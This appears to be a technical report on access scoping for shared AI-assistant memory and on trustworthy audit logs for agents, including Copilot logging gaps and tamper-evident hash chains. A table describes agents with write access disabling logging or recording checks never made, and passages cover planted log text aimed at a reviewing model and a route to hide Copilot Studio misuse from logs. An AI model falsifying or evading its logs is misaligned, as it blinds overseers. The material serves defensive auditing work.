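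In eight small tests, the intersection rule always made the derived item available to the right people, and the item ranked first in four of the tests. When the system did not allow mixed items, the derived item was never available. The intersection rule was less reliable in an existing agent memory system that Liu adapted. In one scenario where the agent should have used a derived item, it wrongly answered all five times that it didn't know.

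The formula needs a complete list of sources, and a language model can't be trusted to write one. Liu has the program record which items were actually used to write a summary, and suppress or quarantine the summary if the list is incomplete. Partial records may not be enough. Shah and Kathrotia cite work on a shared memory for data analysis in which blocking the measured leakage required recording 75–90% of the links between derived data and its sources. The same links are needed when Alice later deletes the original note.

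### Wrong participant data

The rule can leak memory if the harness is wrong about who is reading. Suppose the firm's "deliveries" mailbox is registered to Bob, but Dan reads it too. The harness sets $V(C) = \{\text{Bob}\}$, the subset test passes, and Dan reads what Alice told Bob. None of the four properties prevents this, because they all depend on $V(C)$ being correct.

When the identity data is visibly doubtful, the harness can respond more or less cautiously. The follow-up introduces seven kinds of fault, including missing, outdated, forged and conflicting identities, and compares four responses. The table shows the results before anyone corrected the data.

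| Response to doubtful identity | Forbidden items exposed | Permitted items lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on regardless | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Treat only public items as readable | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Store for the owner alone until resolved | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |
| Quarantine until resolved | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |

All three cautious responses prevented exposure, but they withheld between a quarter and nearly two thirds of what people were entitled to. These figures come from controlled probes, not a sample of real faults. In an office where mailing lists, guest accounts and shared phones make the data doubtful every day, people would often be denied information they were entitled to, and somebody would probably be tempted to turn off the cautious response.

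### Useful facts withheld

Presence in a chat is a poor guide to who may know what was said there. When Alice mentioned March, she said that the directors knew too. But they weren't in the chat, so the fact's audience is {Alice}, and the assistant won't share it with a director who asks about Harlow.

The rule can also withhold a fact that everyone present already knows. Suppose Alice and Bob each tell the assistant privately that the office will close on Friday. The two stored items have the audiences {Alice} and {Bob}. When Alice and Bob chat with the assistant together, neither audience contains both of them, so the assistant can't recall the closure. Liu accepts this overblocking because combining the audiences would require the system to decide that the two remarks state the same fact, and a mistake could leak information.

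The follow-up lets an authorised person widen access to one item at a time through an explicit grant. For example, Alice could grant the March plan to a group containing herself and the directors. The harness checks each grant separately, so granting an item to {Alice, Bob} and to {Alice, Carol} doesn't make it available in a conversation among all three, since nobody approved that group. A summary doesn't inherit grants from its sources. These rules stop access from spreading unnoticed, but Alice has to remember to share each item.

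An owner with access to everything causes the opposite problem. If the firm named Carol as the owner under Liu's original design, the assistant could use Alice's remark whenever Carol talked to it alone. That makes sense for a personal assistant with one user, but Alice may not expect it at work.

### Access graphs instead of audiences

*Collaborative Memory* bases access on what people may currently use and not on where they were. In this framework, Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, record two sets of permissions: which agents each user may call, and which resources, such as databases, each agent may use. Each stored memory lists the agents and resources that helped to create it. When agent $a$ serves user $u$ at time $t$, it may draw on

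$$M(u,a,t) = \{\, m : A(m) \subseteq A(u,t) \;\text{ and }\; R(m) \subseteq R(a,t) \,\}$$

Here $A(m)$ and $R(m)$ are the agents and resources used to create memory $m$, $A(u,t)$ is the set of agents user $u$ may call, and $R(a,t)$ is the set of resources agent $a$ may use.

If a stock agent uses the supplier database to work out Harlow's delivery record for Alice, Bob can benefit from the answer as long as he is allowed to call the stock agent. A new colleague gains access to old results when she receives the permissions and loses it when someone revokes them. Under the audience rule, she would have no access without a grant, and changing departments wouldn't by itself end Bob's access.

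But the formula works better for knowledge from databases than for users' remarks. Alice's sentence about March came from Alice herself, so if the mail agent stored it, anyone allowed to call that agent could meet both conditions. Rezazadeh and colleagues therefore also divide memory into a private and a shared tier, and whether others can retrieve the remark depends on the policy that decides what to write to each. In their experiments, they instructed GPT-4o to redact, anonymise or paraphrase memories before storage, but they concede that a language model may breach a policy. The formula also applies to one user at a time, so it doesn't determine what an agent may say in a group where people have different permissions.

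Their tests measure usefulness more than security. In one, five users asked overlapping questions about a collection of 609 news articles. When half the questions overlapped, shared memory reduced calls to the article databases by up to 61% compared with isolated memory, while average accuracy stayed above 90%. All five users had full permissions, so the test doesn't show how the access graph's restrictions would affect these results. In another test, the researchers granted and revoked permissions over time, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed at each stage. As expected, accuracy fell as the researchers revoked permissions.

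### What scoping costs in usefulness

Liu's follow-up compares several ways to enforce the same scope. It measures Recall@5, the share of the evidence needed for a question that appears among the five retrieved items, counting only evidence that everyone present is permitted to see. Each history contained up to eight distractors, which were similar facts about other people.

| Retrieval method | Recall@5 | Contexts with forbidden items |
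|---|---|---|
| Whole store, no scope | 0.674 | 82% |
| Separate store for each session | 0.740 | 0% |
| Rank, take 20, then apply the audience rule | 0.972 | 0% |
| Apply the audience rule, then rank | 0.972 | 0% |

The unscoped search did worst because other people's facts took up some of the five places in its results. On one type of question, its recall fell from 0.974 with no distractors to 0.616 with eight. The audience rule stayed at 0.974 throughout, since the distractors never became candidates. Separate stores failed because they couldn't retrieve what the person had heard in another conversation, and retrieving more items never raised their recall above 0.75. Filtering after ranking didn't lower recall here because eight distractors can't fill 20 places, though they could fill all the places if there were only five.

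Liu concludes that the rule does not reduce recall, which is true for permitted evidence, the only evidence the measure counts. The office closure that Alice and Bob both know about would not count toward the score, because the rule doesn't permit it. The advantage over an unscoped search also depends on the distractors. All the methods had identical recall on three sets of conversations from other researchers, where no other person's facts competed for places in the results.

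In a small pilot with 32 histories, answers were also more often correct with the audience rule. Reviewers, mostly AI models, marked 120 of 160 answers correct with the unscoped search, compared with 160 of 160 and 157 of 159 with Liu's two versions of the rule. None of the wrong answers gave another person's fact in place of the right one. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna made that mistake in 7 of 9,984 judged answers with the unscoped search and never with the rule, but seven cases were too few for the planned statistical test to confirm a difference. Because 82% of the unscoped contexts contained something a viewer had no right to see, checking answers for this mistake would miss most of the exposure.

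*GateMem* (2026) tests usefulness and secrecy together, with shared assistants in hospitals, offices, education and households. Its 2,218 test points check whether the assistant answers people who are entitled to an answer ($U$), how often it fails to protect information from those who aren't ($A$), and how often it fails to forget what somebody asked it to delete ($F$). The overall score is

$$\text{MGS} = U\,(1-A)\,(1-F)$$

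An assistant that got each part right 90% of the time would score only 0.73. One that refused everybody would score zero, because refusing an authorised person counts as a failure in $U$.

No tested method did well on all three. Putting the entire history in the prompt often gave the best overall score but used many tokens. Retrieval and dedicated memory systems used fewer tokens in some settings but still disclosed forbidden or deleted information. These results don't show how well an audience rule would work. Liu tried to use *GateMem* and found that none of its test points stated an authoritative audience. Many of the test points depend on roles. For example, a relative may know the time of a patient's appointment but not the laboratory results.

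### What Amazon and Microsoft document

Amazon and Microsoft have described how they scope memory in their products. Neither account includes leakage measurements, so both are evidence of the intended design but not of how well it works.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends dividing memory by session, user, tenant, agent or group in *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*. Its memory service, AgentCore Memory, stores items under paths called namespaces. A path can contain a placeholder for the user's identifier, which the service fills in at each call. Separate access policies limit which paths an agent's role may reach, so the authorisation layer can still refuse a request if the agent builds the wrong path. But if one role serves both Alice and Bob, its policy has to allow both their paths, so it won't block a mix-up between them unless the firm also issues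 narrower permissions for each session.

AWS accepts shared memory but warns against sharing by default. For product knowledge that every support agent reads, for example, it recommends a named path with explicit permissions. It also advises customers to set alarms for attempts to read across namespaces and to test the isolation with simulated attacks.

Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot's memories are subject to tenant isolation and to the same security and compliance policies as other mailbox data. One of Microsoft's design principles is that deterministic systems, not instructions to the model, should control access to memory. Another is that the system should treat retrieval as a risk decision and recheck a memory for relevance, freshness and tampering before using it. Microsoft presents these principles as goals it is working toward, so customers shouldn't assume that all of them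 are already in force.

### Tenant, user, audience or purpose

Scoping by tenant keeps Harlow from searching the firm's memory, and every provider with more than one customer needs it. It would not have helped Alice, since she and Bob work for the same tenant. MemClaw's direct lookup had the same limitation when it checked only the tenant.

Scoping by user would have kept the March plan from Bob. But a user filter checks who made the request, not who will see the reply. If Alice asks about Harlow in a group chat, the filter retrieves her private notes, and the assistant may discuss the March plan in front of everyone. As Liu points out, a tag with a user's name doesn't show whether that person said something alone or in a group. The owner labels that So and colleagues tested show the model whose credential it is reading. They are useful as a second layer, but they don't show who will see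 the reply either.

The audience rule handles the group chat but doesn't govern what leaves the conversation. When Alice asks the assistant to write to Harlow, she is the only viewer, so the rule allows the March plan into the context and the model can still put it in the letter. A harness could keep the plan out by counting the letter's recipients as viewers, but that would also keep out any other private note that might have helped Alice negotiate. Liu's guarantee covers neither the authorisation of actions nor norms about information within one audience. A malicious tool can also extract Alice's memories during her own session, as SPORE did.

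Memory can be scoped more narrowly, to a single task. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace that colleagues can load, containing task specifications, tool settings and generated files but no transcripts or reasoning. Owners, stewards and viewers have different rights over it. A chance remark about March would disappear with the transcript, unless the agent had put it in one of the saved items. The assistant would also forget anything useful that Alice had mentioned while working on something else, though remembering such things is often why people want memory.

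Purpose would have kept the heart surgery out of the flight booking, where there was one user and no wrong audience. A harness could combine it with the other scopes:

$$\text{admit } m \iff \text{tenant matches} \;\text{ and }\; V(C) \subseteq \text{Aud}(m) \;\text{ and }\; \text{purpose} \in P(m)$$

where $P(m)$ is the set of purposes for which the agent may use the memory. An ordinary program can test all three conditions, but the messaging service and the login supply the data only for tenant and audience. Somebody, or some model, has to decide that a diagnosis may serve medical appointments and not travel, and to recognise which purpose a new request has. Reasonable people disagree about such labels, and each added condition can withhold something useful. It seems more practical to list purposes for a few kinds of information where a mistake is serious, such as health and pay, than for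 every remark about a supplier.

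## What an audit log must show and how it can be false

Whichever scope rule the firm adopts, Carol needs the log to check whether the harness followed it. Suppose Bob's email to Harlow involved four events: Bob made his request, the harness retrieved Alice's note about March, the model called the mail tool, and the mail server accepted the message. Carol has to ask five questions about this log, because it can be sound in one respect and wrong in another.

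### Five properties of a log

Occurrence means that every event in the log happened, and completeness means that no event is missing from it. A log that shows Bob's request, the tool call and the delivery but omits the retrieval has occurrence but lacks completeness. Financial auditors test the two separately, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. They check that the recorded transactions took place and that the books include every transaction.

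A log entry has integrity if it hasn't changed since the harness wrote it, but it can still be false. For example, if the harness writes "email sent" as soon as the model calls the mail tool, and the mail server then rejects the message, the entry is false even though no one has altered it.

A log is complete when every relevant event has an entry, so somebody first has to decide which events are relevant. A complete log can still have its entries in the wrong order. If the memory service's clock runs two minutes ahead of the harness's, the retrieval may appear after the email. Carol would then think the assistant wrote about March before it saw Alice's note, and would wrongly suspect Bob.

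A log can list events in the correct order and still lack correct attribution, which requires each entry to name the right actor. If Dan makes the request at Bob's unlocked computer, the log shows all four events in the right sequence under Bob's name. Agents make attribution harder because one action can involve the person who asked, the agent that acted and the account it used. An entry that names only the firm's mail account is accurate but doesn't help Carol much, since all three employees send mail through it.

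Finally, a log can name every actor correctly but still lack integrity. Someone with write access could change the recipient in Bob's entry from Harlow to another supplier without changing Bob's name.

### When a log goes wrong, and who can cause it

The remedy depends on when the failure arises. An event may never reach the log, an entry may be false when the harness writes it, someone may change or delete it later, or an accurate entry may contain text that misleads whoever reads it. The table gives an example of how each party could cause each failure. "Operator" means the organisation that runs the agent.

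| Failure | Operator | Harness | Intruder | Agent with write access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event never recorded | Turns logging off or keeps only a sample | Skips some kinds of event | Turns logging off before acting | Changes a logging setting while fixing something else |
| Entry false when written | Lets several people share an account | Records a requested action as completed | Acts under a stolen login | Logs a check that it never made |
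| Entry changed or deleted later | Edits the file | Overwrites old entries when the file is full | Removes traces | Clears out a folder that holds the log |
| Planted text misleads the reader | Adds a misleading comment | Stores outside text without marking it as quoted | Sends the agent a message that imitates a log entry | Copies text from a document into its own notes |

Many of these failures can happen without bad intent. An operator who logs only one run in a hundred to save storage loses as many events as one who deliberately hides the other 99, and an agent that clears out a folder containing logs may be doing what its user asked.

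Unlike the other cases, planted text can leave all five properties intact. Suppose a supplier sends the firm an email containing a line that looks like an approval by Carol. The assistant reads the email and the harness records its text exactly. The log is then a correct record of a misleading email. The supplier can do this without access to the log, by writing to an address that the assistant reads. A person who skims the log may mistake the line for a real approval. The risk is greater if the firm has a language model review its logs, because the planted line could be an instruction to that model. Keeping outside text in a separate field helps an ordinary program ignore it, but doesn't help a model that receives the whole entry.

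OWASP (2025), a foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, released a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025 and updated a longer catalogue of threats to match. The catalogue lists actions that nobody can trace or account for under "repudiation and untraceability". In one scenario, an attacker manipulates a financial system's records so that unauthorised transactions are missing or incomplete. In another, an attacker gets a security agent to act with hardly any logging. In a third, which involves no attacker, systematic logging failures leave a regulated company unable to verify whether its agent's decisions complied with the rules. Elsewhere in the catalogue, false product details planted in a sales agent's answers build up in its memory and logs. These scenarios are meant for planning, so they describe possible failures without estimating how often they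 happen.

### Two gaps in Microsoft's logs

Researchers have documented two cases in Microsoft products where the log omitted events, and neither required anyone to touch the log.

Microsoft 365 Copilot can find and summarise a firm's files. When it reads a file for a user, the audit log normally records an interaction with Copilot, not the user opening the file directly, so it attributes the access fairly precisely. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, by the security company Pistachio, describes a gap in these entries that the company reported. In July 2025, a Pistachio researcher testing a feature that depended on the entries noticed that some were missing. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot still read the file, but the log did not record it. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read documents unnoticed,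 and an ordinary user might have left the same gap by accident.

According to Pistachio, Microsoft classified the flaw as "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. It did not assign the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier used to track vulnerabilities. Microsoft first said this was because customers didn't have to install anything, and later said that in such cases it gave CVE numbers only to "critical" flaws. In a call on 14 August, it said it had no plans to tell customers. Pistachio also learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had found and disclosed the problem a year earlier.

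Only one side of the correspondence is public in this account, and Pistachio sells security products, but its main objection doesn't depend on how either side behaved. A software fix makes later entries correct but can't restore the missing ones, so a customer who never hears about the gap will go on treating the old log as complete. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes no specific harm. That is weak reassurance, because an investigator would have needed the missing entries to find any.

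The more recent case concerns Copilot Studio, which firms use to build their own agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes tests at Datadog, a monitoring company. The team created an agent, carried out administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Four kinds of event were missing: changing an agent's login requirement, changing the logging of its conversations, sharing it with other users, and publishing a new version.

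The omissions were more serious in combination. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users, turned off its conversation log, published the change and then questioned the agent from outside the firm. The audit log would have shown none of the changes. It would also have left out the conversations, because Copilot Studio audits interactions only when the user is logged in. Knowles presents this as a possibility and doesn't report that anyone did it.

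Datadog reported the gap on 2 September 2025, and by mid-October all four events were appearing in the log. In November, two of them, the change of login requirement and the change to conversation logging, were unreliable again. Microsoft worked on another fix, but in March 2026 it said that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Knowles wrote that month that it persisted. Datadog had also reported that a fifth event was missing. Microsoft replied that this was intended and removed the event from the documented list of what the log should contain.

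Signing these logs would not have helped, because the missing entries were never recorded. Datadog found the gap by performing known actions and checking whether the log recorded them. Carol could do the same with a few harmless test emails, but she would have to repeat the test, since Copilot Studio passed in October and failed in November.

### The claim that a person approves every email

Even a good log can't show whether a badly worded claim is true. In Zhao's worked example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao constructed the case for teaching and ran no agent, so the results don't measure how often such claims are true.

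Under Zhao's definition, a claim is auditable only if it specifies in advance the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. An auditor must also be able to obtain the records. A claim that an agent's actions were approved doesn't meet this definition if it fails to specify what counts as approval, which period it covers and which records would prove it wrong.

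The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent sends the email. A grant is a permission from an authorisation server, a separate system that controls what the agent may do. The grant must name the recipient and include a hash of the attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

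This claim is narrower than the original. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, such as Bob's to Harlow, and it allows a person to approve a batch instead of each email. But it can be checked against three records: the log the agent writes itself, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the delivery log of a mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

If $E$ is the set of emails in scope, the claim is

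$$\forall e \in E:\; \text{a valid grant covers } e$$

The claim is contradicted if any email in $E$ lacked a valid grant. It is supported only if the records show that they include every email in $E$ and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. Contradicting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting it, but a grant's absence from the grant log proves a violation only if that log is complete for the relevant period.

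Zhao takes the claim through five states of evidence.

In **State A**, the auditor has only the agent's settings, which are its list of tools and a configuration that includes an approval step. The mail tool has no limit on recipients, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. That is a useful finding about the configuration, but the settings contain no record of any email, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim about March is true.

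**In State B, three records match.** The agent's log identifies a grant for an email called tx-19. The authorisation server logged a person's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 and computed a matching hash. This email therefore complied. To support the whole claim, the auditor would also have to match every other delivery in March in the same way, and none of the five states includes those matches.

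**State C (confirmation without a grant).** On 6 March, the agent emailed an attachment to an outside press address. Its log entry, tx-23, includes the user's confirmation from the chat window but names no grant. The gateway confirms the delivery. The authorisation server's log is complete for the period in which somebody could have issued a grant, and it contains none that fits. This contradicts the claim, and records about other emails can't change that.

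**State D: a lost record.** The entry for tx-31 also names no grant, and it lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The person may have approved a grant that no surviving record shows, so this email is undecidable. The auditor should not report it as a violation, but should report the lost log as a separate problem.

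**State E: an extra email.** The agent's log is signed and passes its integrity check, but it lists three emails, and the gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log doesn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the claim is still undecidable because nobody has established that the agent sent it, and the claim doesn't cover emails sent by a person.

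Tx-23 and the fourth email both went out without a grant on record, but only tx-23 can be attributed to the agent, because the agent logged sending it. The firm would have been harder to catch if the agent had left that entry out. Zhao's remedy is to have the gateway record which program sent each email, so that attribution doesn't depend on the agent's log.

The same method would help Carol. If she told the directors that the assistant never reveals confidential plans, an auditor would have trouble testing the claim, because no field in a log shows whether a sentence gives away a plan. She could instead claim that every supplier email in February drew only on memory items that the requester was allowed to see. If the harness logged its retrievals, the entries for Bob's email would show that this claim is false. Without those entries, no one could tell whether it was true, but Carol would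 know what to have the harness record next time.

### Why a click in the chat window is weak evidence

In state C, a person may really have clicked "yes". The firm could object, with some justification, that Zhao replaced its claim with a stricter one and refuted that instead. The verdict on tx-23 shows a breach of P-7, and Zhao says explicitly that it doesn't show the user didn't intend to send the email. But the click can't establish the firm's original claim either.

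The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, so the agent's log for 6 March would be the same whether the user read the request and clicked or a bug in the interface wrote the confirmation without a click. An auditor with only that log has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if there was no click, so an auditor who wants never to be wrong can't give that verdict even if the user did click. A record from the authorisation server distinguishes the two cases, provided that the agent can't write to that server's log.

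Even a genuine confirmation may not cover what the agent did. If the interface asks Bob only "Send this email?" while the recipient is off the screen, or the agent changes the attachment after he agrees, the log could show a genuine confirmation beside an action that nobody approved. P-7 ties the grant to a recipient and a hash, so a changed file no longer matches.

A draft on agent identity (2026) at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards, contains a similar rule. Confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the system must bind them to a grant from the authorisation server. For example, the server could send a request to an app on the user's phone and record the answer itself. According to the draft, this needs more design work because the existing protocol is poorly suited to confirmations in the middle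 of a task.

Even better evidence of approval doesn't show that people understood what they approved. Bob might have properly approved the email to Harlow, with the sentence about March in plain sight, because he assumed Harlow already knew. Asking people to confirm each action separately may make this worse, since they can get used to clicking "yes". Zhao therefore prefers one careful approval for a defined batch of actions.

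### What OWASP and the IETF ask logs to contain

OWASP's catalogue recommends comprehensive logging, including of tool calls and messages between agents, along with extra descriptive data, cryptographic checks and real-time monitoring. It says that logs generated by AI should be signed and immutable. Against memory poisoning, it recommends snapshots of the agent's memory for later investigation. A snapshot would show Carol that the note about March was in the store, but not that the harness put it in Bob's context. *What is the OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI*, a summary by the log software vendor Graylog, says the Top 10 recommends that operators log agent activity continuously and track the agent's goals and tool use.

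These are broad recommendations, and two firms could follow them with very different logs. The IETF draft is more specific. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, wrote the version that an IETF working group has since adopted and renamed draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The July text requires tamper-evident audit records with at least these seven fields:

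- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system that it acts for, if there is one
- the tool or resource that it is using
- the action requested and whether the system allowed it
- the time and an identifier that links related records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause

The first two fields address attribution, and the fifth helps establish the order of events and match records from different systems. But according to a separate IETF draft on audit architecture, existing mechanisms often record isolated events and don't consistently show who delegated a task to whom. The identity draft also doesn't define a signed record of the authorisation decision itself, according to another IETF draft, from July 2026. A log entry may therefore show that the system allowed an action but not give an auditor independent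 proof of the decision.

Zhao finds a more basic gap in the working group's version. The minimum fields include the action requested but not its arguments, the details that determine what the action does. For an email, these include the recipient and the attachment. Suppose the firm's assistant logged only the minimum for Bob's message. The entry would show that the assistant, acting for Bob, requested to send an email at 14:02 and that the system allowed it. The entry would look the same if the email had gone to a newspaper. Nobody could use it to test P-7, which depends on the recipient and the attachment. By Zhao's reading, OWASP does ask operators to log such arguments, in its Top 10 entry on tool misuse.

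The list also lacks fields for the memories in the agent's context and for the result of an action, so the entry would look the same if the mail server had rejected the message. Operators can add the missing fields, and the draft recommends that they be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task, but a product could record only the seven listed fields and leave Carol unable to trace the leak. The draft is unfinished and not yet binding, so the list can still change.

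Zhao proposes adding the arguments to the minimum a log must show. A more detailed log can also leak more, so Zhao would limit the independent record to the fields that the decision rule needs. For P-7, those fields are the recipient and a hash of the file, which let an auditor check which file left the firm without storing it in the log.

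## Tamper-evident logs

Hashes, which let an auditor identify an attachment, can also reveal changes to the log itself. If every entry includes a hash of the one before it, anyone who later changes an entry leaves a mismatch unless they also recalculate the hashes that follow. Such a log is tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect changes but the log doesn't prevent them. How much a reader can conclude from matching hashes depends on who could have recalculated them.

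### A chain of three entries

A cryptographic hash function converts data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, which all the systems in this section use, produces a 32-byte digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given digest, or to find two inputs with the same digest.

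The hash function works on exact bytes, so two programs that write the same fields in a different order get different digests. A well-designed logging program therefore converts each entry to a standard form, with a fixed field order and number format, before hashing it.

To build the chain, the program joins each entry to the previous digest and hashes the result:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{entry}_i)$$

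Here $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins two pieces of data, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. The table shows three entries about Bob's email to Harlow. The digests are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | What the program hashes | Stored digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bob asks for an email to Harlow | $h_0$ and entry 1 | 4c1e |
| 2. The harness retrieves Alice's note about March | 4c1e and entry 2 | 9b07 |
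| 3. The mail server accepts the email | 9b07 and entry 3 | e25d |

Suppose somebody tries to blame Bob by changing entry 2 so that the harness appears to have retrieved one of Bob's own notes. Carol runs a program that recalculates the digests from the top. Entry 1 gives 4c1e, which matches. Entry 2 now gives 71fa, but the log has 9b07, so the check fails there. Replacing the failing digest moves the failure to the next entry. If the person also replaced 9b07 with 71fa, entry 2 would pass, but entry 3 would fail because hashing 71fa with entry 3 gives 0d83 instead of e25d.

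### Rewriting the chain or cutting it short

The repairs end at the last entry. Once the person has also replaced e25d with 0d83, every check passes. SHA-256 is public and needs no password, so anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate all its hashes.

Deleting only entry 3 is even easier. The other two entries form a valid chain, which records that Bob made a request and the harness retrieved a note, but not that an email was sent.

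In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) report finding the same weakness when they tested their logging system for agents. They edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. With only a hash chain, the verifier detected the changes at every position except the last. Each event stores the digest of the event before it, so no digest covers the final event. Storing each entry's own digest too, as in the table above, would expose a careless edit of the last entry, but an intruder could avoid detection by recalculating that one digest.

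Carol needs something to compare the log with that the intruder can't reproduce.

### Keyed digests and a test with 500 alterations

One option is to mix a secret key $K$ into each digest, using a standard construction called HMAC:

$$t_i = \text{HMAC}(K,\; i \,\|\, \text{entry}_i \,\|\, t_{i-1})$$

Without $K$, an intruder can't calculate a valid tag $t_i$ for a changed entry. The protection assumes that the intruder doesn't have the key.

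Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a log of this kind. It records people's decisions on whether a halted agent may resume. The test applied five alterations to logs of ten entries, 100 times each:

- changing a value in a middle entry
- removing the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing a tag with random characters
- forging the first entry's tag and copying it into the second entry, so that the link looked intact

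The verifier detected all 500 alterations. This confirms that the program applies the construction correctly, but the result was almost certain because the simulated attacker never had the key, and a random 256-bit tag is valid with a probability of 1 in $2^{256}$. Repeating each alteration 100 times therefore adds very little to trying it once.

The result is weak evidence of protection against an intruder on the machine that writes the log. The logging program needs the key for every entry, so the intruder can probably read the key too and recalculate all ten tags. The test also didn't include removing the last entries. If someone drops the last three of ten entries, the other seven still have valid tags, contrary to Fernandez's claim that any deletion breaks the chain. An intruder with the log's key could remove or reorder decisions in this system but couldn't invent one, because each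 decision is also signed with a key that only the person who made it should hold.

Another drawback of a shared key is that anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. Kodathala (2026) acknowledges this in *aiAuthZ*, where an authorisation gateway authenticates user messages with HMAC. The operator, who holds the keys, can trust the tags, but an outsider who distrusts the operator has no reason to accept them.

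### Keys that change with every entry

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey limited the damage from a stolen key in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). In their approach, the logging program uses each key once, derives the next key from it and erases the old one:

$$K_{i+1} = H(K_i)$$

A trusted person keeps the first key somewhere else and can derive all the others from it to check the log. Suppose an intruder breaks in when the log has 499 entries and the machine holds only $K_{500}$. The intruder can calculate $K_{501}$ and every later key, but would have to run $H$ backwards to get $K_{499}$. The intruder therefore can't change any of the first 499 entries without being detected.

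This protection only works if the program erases every copy of the old keys, including those in backups. It also doesn't cover entries written after the break-in, since the intruder has valid keys from then on. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit in their system.

Evolving keys only partly protect against deletion. If the intruder removes entries 480 to 499 and continues the log, the next entry needs $K_{480}$, which no longer exists on the machine, so the verifier will find the break. But if the log stops at entry 479, every remaining tag is valid. The verifier then needs another way to tell that entries are missing, such as a rule that the program must write a closing entry when it shuts down.

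### Signatures, write-once storage and anchors

A digital signature uses two keys. The private key creates signatures and the public key checks them, so an outside auditor can verify Carol's log without being able to forge it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) acknowledges in *NovaFabric* that whoever holds the private key can still produce a valid record of something that never happened, and that no later check will reveal it. In that system, the process that runs the agent saves events with their digests but never signs its own record. A separate collector signs it.

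Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set period has passed. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer it in their cloud services. It protects log entries even from an intruder who has every key, if the storage provider enforces the rule and the firm chose a long enough period. The entries must also reach storage before the intruder breaks in. An intruder who can't alter the stored log may still be able to stop the harness from sending new entries.

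An anchor is a digest of the log's current state, held by a party that the log's keeper doesn't control. Suppose the firm sends e25d to its outside accountant at three o'clock. The digest doesn't reveal the email's text. If someone later rewrites the chain, its third digest will no longer be e25d, and if someone deletes entry 3, the log will be shorter than the one the accountant has on record. Carol has to get the value from the accountant, because someone who changes the log could also change a copy kept next to it.

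Anything written since the last anchor remains exposed. If the firm anchors after every $n$ entries and an entry arrives every $\Delta$ seconds on average, an intruder can rewrite up to about

$$w = n\,\Delta$$

seconds of history. With an anchor every 100 entries and one entry per second, this is 100 seconds. An anchor also can't restore lost text. If the log disappears, e25d proves that some log existed, but nobody can recover its contents from the digest.

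### Proving one entry without showing the rest

Suppose Harlow's lawyer asks for proof that the log contains entry 2, and Carol doesn't want to disclose the whole log. With the chain above, Carol has to hand over every later entry, because the lawyer needs their full text to recalculate the final digest. If the program hashed each entry first and chained those digests, she could keep the text of the later entries private. But for an entry halfway through a log of 80 million, she would still have to supply 40 million 32-byte digests, which is more than a gigabyte.

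A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter by hashing entries in pairs. For four entries, the program first hashes each one to get $L_1$ to $L_4$, then combines the results:

$$a = H(L_1 \,\|\, L_2), \qquad b = H(L_3 \,\|\, L_4), \qquad r_4 = H(a \,\|\, b)$$

The last value, $r_4$, is the root, and it depends on all four entries. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, Carol gives the lawyer only the entry and two digests, $L_1$ and $b$. The lawyer hashes the entry to get $L_2$, combines it with $L_1$ to get $a$, combines $a$ with $b$, and compares the result with a root obtained from a trusted source. This is called an inclusion proof.

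Doubling the number of entries adds only one digest to the proof. The number required is $\log_2 n$, rounded up. Since

$$2^{26} = 67{,}108{,}864 < 80{,}000{,}000 < 2^{27} = 134{,}217{,}728,$$

an entry in a log of 80 million needs 27 digests, which take up 864 bytes. Crosby and Wallach developed tree-based event logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). According to Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, they showed that 3 KB of proof is enough for a log of this size, so a complete proof in their system evidently carries more than the bare path. Zhang's own system for agents needs 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which is exactly 14 digests, the number the formula gives.

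A second kind of proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the lawyer kept $r_4$ and the log now has six entries. The new root is

$$r_6 = H(r_4 \,\|\, c), \qquad c = H(L_5 \,\|\, L_6)$$

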